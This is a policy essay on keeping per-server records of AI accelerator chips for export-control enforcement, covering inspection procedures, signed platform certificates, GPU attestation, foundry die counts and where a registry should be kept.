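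For chips that are powered off, Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests. BIS would pick a GPU serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The short deadline would make it hard to fetch the chip from another country. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centres already replace faulty GPUs. However, to take one GPU out of a liquid-cooled HGX server, a technician would have to shut down eight accelerators and remove the cold plates. The owner would also have to know which of its servers contained the requested chip, and BIS would need a list of serial numbers to choose from.

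## Keeping a record of which chips are in which server

An official needs a list of which AI chips are in which server, both to choose a chip for a return request and to tell three missing servers from 24 faulty chips. The integrator's as-built list describes a server only as it left the factory, so the list needs a new entry whenever someone sells the server, repairs it or moves its parts.

### The minimum record

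Seven pieces of information about each accelerator are enough.

| Field | Who knows it first | What an investigator uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier | Nvidia | Recognising one accelerator, in a server or loose |
| Baseboard serial | Nvidia's contractor | Telling a replaced module from a replaced board |
| Server serial | Integrator | Finding the machine from its label or invoice |
| Holder | Seller | Knowing whom to ask |
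| Site | Holder | Knowing where to send an inspector |
| Date | Whoever makes the change | Putting events in order |
| Event | Whoever makes the change | Explaining why the entry differs from the last one |

For Nvidia GPUs, the first field should hold both the printed serial number and the identifier that the chip returns in attestation, because a photograph of the label shows only the serial number and a cryptographic check gives only the identifier.

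The sample entries below follow server S57, one of the 100 servers in the order. Its baseboard is B57 and its eight accelerators are C1 to C8.

| Date | Event | Chips | Baseboard | Server | Holder | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Server built | C1–C8 | B57 | S57 | Integrator | Factory |
| 20 March | Sold and delivered | C1–C8 | B57 | S57 | Cloud company | Kuala Lumpur |
| 9 July | Faulty module removed | C3 | None | None | Integrator | Repair centre |
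| 9 July | Replacement fitted | C9 | B57 | S57 | Cloud company | Kuala Lumpur |
| 5 October | Baseboard moved | C1, C2, C4–C9 | B57 | S101 | Cloud company | Kuala Lumpur |

The record keeper adds lines and never overwrites old ones, so an investigator can see where a chip was in May as well as where it is now. The last line shows why S57 has no GPUs after October.

The entry for C3 matters too, because a faulty module that leaves a server is easy to forget and someone may repair and resell it. C3 needs another entry when the repair centre scraps it, repairs it or sends it to a new customer.

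### Comparing a running server with its record

An inspector can check a server against this record in six steps.

1. Get the recorded list from whoever keeps it, not from the server's owner, and choose the servers to check without telling the owner in advance.
2. Read the server's serial number from the label and from the management controller, and make sure they agree.
3. Start the server with software that the inspector has brought, since the owner could have altered the software already on it.
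4. Read the baseboard's serial number and every GPU's identifiers, and ask each GPU for attestation.
5. Compare the identifiers with the recorded list and sort the differences into three groups.
6. Look for an explanation of each difference, then save the reading as a new entry.

We can define the three groups in step 5 using R, the recorded set of chips, and F, the set that the inspector reads.

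- Missing chips are in R but not in F.
- Unexpected chips are in F but not in R.
- Duplicated chips appear in readings from two servers at about the same time.

A chip that a server no longer detects may still be in its socket. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article on the XE9680, an eight-GPU server, describes a fault that makes one or more GPUs invisible to the host. If one chip is missing and no unexpected chip appears in the server, the inspector should look for an error message before asking where the chip went.

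Besides test swaps between servers, another ordinary reason for an unexpected chip is advance replacement, in which the owner receives a new GPU before returning the old one. *GPU Hardware Failure*, a support page from the American integrator Exxact, mentions this practice. For a few days the owner may have nine GPUs for an eight-GPU server, and any of them could be in a different machine.

Two servers reporting the same chip number is harder to explain innocently. A technician may have moved the chip between readings, but if both servers were running with that number at the same time, at least one of them is reporting a false number.

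### One server with two changed modules

Suppose an inspector checks S57 on 20 August, before anyone moves the baseboard. The server reports C1, C2, C4, C5, C6, C7, C9 and an unfamiliar chip, X1.

| Compared with | Missing | Unexpected | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| As-built list from 2 March | C3, C8 | C9, X1 | None |
| Record updated on 9 July | C8 | X1 | None |

The as-built list alone gives two mismatches that look the same. The July entries account for C3 and C9, which leaves C8 and X1.

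The inspector should first search for C8 in readings from the other 99 servers. If C8 is in S12, and X1 is the chip S12 should have, a technician has swapped the two. Otherwise the inspector can ask Nvidia and the integrator about X1. If the integrator received it as a warranty spare in August, the repair notice is probably late, and C8 should be at the repair centre or on its way there.

If nobody has a repair record, the owner has to produce C8. An owner who can't has lost track of one accelerator out of 800, which does not prove smuggling. The same result in 60 of the 100 servers would be much more worrying. Someone could take one good module from each and replace it with a cheap or broken one, and every server label and baseboard serial number would still be correct.

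### How many false alarms would late repair notices cause?

At a replacement rate of 3.3% a year, one of the estimates for recent clusters, the order of 100 servers has about 26 replacements a year. If each notice takes 30 days to reach the record, the average number of replacements still waiting for a notice is

26 × 30 / 365 ≈ 2.1

That is easy to handle for one buyer, but a registry covering 100,000 such servers would have about 2,200 unexplained replacements at any time, far too many to treat each as a possible crime. Cutting the delay to three days would reduce the number to about 220.

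A grace period would deal with most of these. The registry could wait 30 days before asking about one or two changed modules, but ask at once about three or more in the same server. Each module has about a 0.27% chance of being replaced in a given 30 days. If modules fail independently, the chance that at least three of a server's eight are replaced in that time is about one in a million, so 100,000 servers would produce roughly one such false alarm a year. The true number would be higher because faults cluster in certain servers and technicians sometimes replace a whole baseboard.

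### Signed parts lists

The computer industry already has a format for recording what is inside a server, called a platform certificate. It is a digitally signed file that describes a machine and can include a list of its parts. Editing the list afterwards invalidates the signature. The format comes from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body that also wrote the standard for the TPM, a small security chip found in many computers. Each certificate refers to the TPM in a particular machine, so nobody can pass it off as another machine's certificate.

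However, a platform certificate can be valid without identifying any GPUs. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020) requires fields including the manufacturer, the model and a reference to the TPM, but the platform's serial number and the list of parts are optional.

*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), practice guide SP 1800-34, describes a trial of these certificates by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide covers laptops and three servers, from Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Intel. Dell's version is called Secured Component Verification (SCV).

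1. After assembly, the factory collects data on the server's parts. The management controller creates a private key, and Dell signs a certificate that contains the parts list.
2. On delivery, the customer runs Dell's checking software, which needs no internet connection. It verifies Dell's signature and asks the management controller to prove that it has the matching key.
3. If either test fails, the software stops. Otherwise it reads the parts now in the server and compares them with the list.
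4. It reports any swapped or missing part as a mismatch and writes a log of what it expected and what it found.

This is close to the inspector's procedure above. Before checking the Dell and HPE servers, NIST's staff also booted them over the network into a separate operating system, so the check did not depend on software that came with the servers.

To imitate a swapped part, NIST staff gave the Intel software the file for a different machine, and in another test they changed the hardware of a virtual machine. The software detected the mismatch both times. Diamond and colleagues say their analysis was not a "red-team exercise", meaning that nobody played the part of a determined attacker. The tests are therefore good evidence that the software detects differences that nobody has tried to hide, but weaker evidence that it would stop a smuggler with time and equipment.

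#### Updating a certificate after a repair

A repaired server fails its next check because its parts no longer match the factory list. To fix this, the TCG defines a second kind of file, the delta certificate, which lists only added, changed or removed parts and refers to the previous certificate. For S57, the July delta would list C3 as removed and C9 as added. Applying every delta in order to the original certificate gives the current parts list.

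According to the Trusted Computing Group, which published version 2.1 of the format in January 2026, any entity can issue a platform certificate, and the person checking it decides whether to trust the issuer. Diamond and colleagues expect the server's owner to issue most updates, called deltas. That suits a company guarding against tampering by outsiders, but an export inspector is worried about the owner. An owner who had sold eight GPUs to a smuggler could sign a valid delta that removed them from the server's record.

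Dell handles updates more strictly. Its technicians use special tools to generate a new parts list, which Dell then signs. An export registry could similarly accept an owner's reported change only after the server's maker had confirmed the repair.

A delta also cannot cover a replaced TPM. On many servers the TPM is on or attached to the motherboard, so a motherboard repair may require a new original certificate. Whoever keeps the record then has to link the old and new certificates, or the server's history will appear to start on the day of the repair.

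#### Do any of them cover GPUs on a baseboard?

The Trusted Computing Group's format for listing a server's parts can include AI chips. Its *TCG Component Class Registry* (2023) assigns a code to each type of part. One code covers GPUs, including those used for AI. Another covers boards that extend other boards, which could describe a GPU baseboard. An Nvidia employee edited the document, so Nvidia knows about the format.

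The 2020 standard also lets an entry in the parts list refer to the part's own certificate. Nvidia could issue a certificate for baseboard B57 that lists its eight modules, and the integrator could refer to it in the certificate for S57. The integrator would not have to copy GPU serial numbers, and a later reader could see which company vouched for which part. NSA's paccor tool generates certificates, and the agency's *Which Spec Version?* explains how to choose between three versions of the format in the tool.

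It is much less clear that anyone does this for eight-GPU servers. A 2023 Dell guide lists the parts that SCV covers in its rack, tower and cloud servers. They include processors, memory, network cards and "PCIe add-on cards", which would probably include a plug-in GPU. The list does not mention GPU modules. The "baseboard" it mentions is almost certainly the motherboard, because the same list applies to tower servers.

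Dell advertises SCV for its AI servers, including the XE9680, but the advertisement does not list the parts that SCV checks. The 2023 guide may also be out of date. Dell's manuals page, *Secured Component Verification (SCV)*, lists version 2.9.0 from September 2026, and Dell may have added GPU modules by then. None of NIST's three test servers was an AI server, and the parts named in its guide do not include GPUs.

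A buyer or regulator could check whether a given server model's certificates list its GPUs by reading one of them. If it contains eight GPU serial numbers, the integrator already has a signed as-built list. If not, the TCG allows the buyer to create one, but an inspector would have less reason to trust it.

### Proving that a GPU is the one on the list

A signed list shows what the factory recorded. The reading taken years later is easier to fake than the list, because someone might write chip C8's number into a different module or alter the software that displays the number.

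Attestation closes part of this gap because a different module could not sign with C8's key. Nvidia's service also reports whether Nvidia has revoked the chip's certificate. The certificates for such checks are available on a public website, Nvidia Device Identity Services.

The attestation result does not contain the printed serial number, so it proves that a particular chip responded, but not that the chip's serial number is C8. Someone has to record the serial number and the attested identifier together while the chip's history is still certain. The integrator could do this during its final test by running nvidia-smi and attestation in the same session, or Nvidia could supply the pairs from its production records. An inspector who later gets a valid attestation can use the identifier to look up the recorded serial number, and will notice if the software displays a different one.

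Seagate's hard drives in the NIST trial used a simpler method. Each drive's certificate contains its serial number, so the drive proves the number directly when it signs a challenge. Seagate and Intel also combined this check with the check of the server's other parts, so that one command ran both. Nvidia could likewise add the printed serial number to the certificates or attestation results of future GPUs.

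Attestation also doesn't show where the chip is. A server full of worthless parts could forward the inspector's random numbers to eight real GPUs in another country. During a visit, the inspector can prevent this by unplugging the network cables and checking for wireless equipment before collecting the signed reports, which can be verified later. If the results include the optional list of links to switch chips, and eight GPUs list the same switches, those GPUs are probably on one baseboard.

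### A registry run by the government

Somebody has to keep the record and receive the updates. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, evaluated a proposed national registry before the 2024 American election. Under the policy it describes, chip companies would register each high-end AI chip they made, owners would report each transfer, and BIS would run the registry.

Registration is the easier half of the task because the government would need only two or three companies to cooperate. Convergence Analysis estimated that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market.

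Reporting transfers is harder because most of them happen abroad. American law often requires American companies to report where they send sensitive goods, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for requiring two foreign companies to report a sale to each other. It suggested expanding the foreign direct product rules, which extend American export controls to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. A company that refused to report could lose access to American suppliers. Allies would probably object to that much American surveillance of their firms, and Convergence Analysis said BIS lacked the money to enforce the policy without help from Congress.

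The group did not expect Congress to pass such a law soon. Two years later, Congress has not passed the Chip Security Act, which would allow a similar record.

Convergence Analysis predicted that a global registry would quickly reduce smuggling. That seems too optimistic for a registry that relies on owners' reports. Prosecutors in New York and Taiwan allege that buyers lied about who would use the servers, and buyers could lie on transfer reports too. False reports are easier to catch when someone compares the registry with readings from the chips. The registry should also include server serial numbers, so that an inspector can find a particular chip.

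### Counting every chip that TSMC makes

Outsiders would find it hard to check Nvidia's and AMD's registrations. In the blog post about TSMC's records, nacicankaya proposes using the foundry's list of die numbers as an independent count. The proposal is partly meant for a future treaty on AI. If American and Chinese officials distrusted each other's figures, both might accept a Taiwanese factory's production records.

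The post recommends that TSMC protect the list now by publishing a short code calculated from it. A hash function turns any data into such a code, and even a slight change to the data produces a different code. TSMC would build a Merkle tree by calculating a code for each die number, combining the codes in pairs, calculating a new code for each pair, and repeating until one code remained. It would publish only this final code, which reveals nothing about its customers or production. If an employee later deleted a chip from the list, the code recalculated from the list would no longer match the published one.

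To prove that one chip was on the original list, TSMC would have to disclose only that entry and one code from each level of the tree. The tree for a list of n entries has about log₂(n) levels, so 20 codes are enough for a million chips.

nacicankaya justifies the precaution with a case from August 2025, when Taiwanese authorities detained three people for allegedly stealing TSMC's process secrets. Investigators said they had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images. Photographing a screen requires less access than altering a production database, so the case is weak evidence that insiders could erase chips. Still, the precaution would cost very little.

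The count itself is less useful for tracing. Suppose TSMC's list showed dies for 10 million accelerators, and owners could account for 9.4 million. The other 600,000 could be in hidden data centres, but they could also be in warehouses or repair centres, or have been thrown away. The foundry numbers dies before packaging, so some would never have become working products. The difference gives an upper limit on hidden chips of this kind, which would be valuable in treaty talks, but it doesn't locate any of them. The list would also leave out chips from other foundries, such as Samsung, which Nvidia also uses.

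For the rack in Shanghai, a production list would have confirmed only that 72 accelerators existed, which nobody doubted. The post calls where the chips went "the harder question". It mentions a 2019 design by Zhang and Guin in which each company in the supply chain signs the die number when it hands over the chip. The signatures would show who had held the chip, but the record would stop at the first company that declined to sign.

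### Objections to a shared record

Integrators have a good commercial reason to keep their lists private. A list of which servers went to which customers reveals sales, expansion plans and, with a little guesswork, prices. Integrators may be especially reluctant to give it to Nvidia, their main supplier, if Nvidia is starting to build more of the server itself.

TSMC's proposed precaution would also work for integrators. An integrator could publish one code a day for its list of chips, servers and buyers, and disclose individual entries when an investigator had a legal right to them. The integrator would need to mix a secret random number into each entry, because otherwise an outsider could guess serial numbers and test the guesses against any codes the integrator disclosed.

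The cost per server should be small. Factories already run each complete server to test it, so they can read all eight GPUs in the same session. If software, storage and staff time came to $20 per server, which is only a guess, that would be 0.005% of the price of a $400,000 machine. Updates would add to the cost over time. The 100-server order would require about 26 repair notices a year, which at $25 each would add $6.50 per server per year. An integrator with poor records would pay more at the start, and owners of servers already in use would have to take the first readings themselves.

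Dishonest insiders are a bigger problem than cost. Publishing a code stops people from changing an entry later, but it doesn't stop them from entering false information in the first place. In the New York case, the alleged lie was the name of the end user. Supermicro could have recorded every chip in the correct server, published a code the same day, and still listed the wrong holder and site.

### Three places to keep it

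The record could stay with the integrator, go to the chipmaker or go to a government. The table compares what each of these three designs would have added in the Supermicro case in New York and the Gigabyte case if all three had recorded the same seven fields.

| Who keeps the record | Supermicro replicas | Gigabyte rack in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator, which answers requests | Auditors could have asked for GPU numbers that the replicas could not produce, if managers had let them | The same buyer that Gigabyte found, plus the numbers of the 72 GPUs |
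| Chipmaker | Nvidia could have run the check without Supermicro's staff | The buyer's identity, even from one loose GPU |
| Government registry | The Commerce officer could have brought a list and chosen the servers | The buyer's identity without asking Gigabyte, and whether anyone had reported a resale |

A record kept by the integrator is likely to be the most accurate because it is closest to the people who build and repair the servers. In the New York case, however, the two Supermicro managers accused of deceiving the company's auditors might have been able to influence who saw the record. Gigabyte searched its records but has not publicly named the buyer.

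Nvidia would be harder for one integrator's managers to influence. It could also compare servers from different brands and notice if a GPU sold in a Supermicro server turned up in a Gigabyte one. However, Nvidia earns money from the same sales, and the people charged in Taiwan include one of its employees. It would also need the integrators' server numbers. Without them, it could trace a GPU but not a rack label in a loan filing.

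A government registry would have helped the Commerce officer most in December 2025. The officer could have picked ten servers from a list that neither Supermicro nor its customer controlled and asked to read their GPUs. The replicas would have failed the check immediately. The officer could have done something similar with a list from either company, but asking for it might have warned the wrong person. Like any central list of chip locations, a government registry could be stolen, and foreign buyers would distrust it.

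Regular readings could have revealed sooner that the rack had moved from Malaysia to Shanghai. If the Malaysian customer had been required to submit a reading every 90 days, and the rack had left soon after delivery, the first missed reading would have come in early 2026, well before the loan filing in November. No design would have revealed who moved the rack, because that person had no reason to report it.

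Splitting the record between the integrator, Nvidia and the government looks like the best compromise. The integrator would keep the full list, publish a daily code and tell Nvidia which baseboard went into which server. At the time of sale, it would also give the government the chip identifiers, server serial numbers, buyer and site for licensed exports and large orders. An inspector could then prepare a visit without contacting the seller, while details of smaller sales would stay with the integrator until someone had a reason to ask for them.
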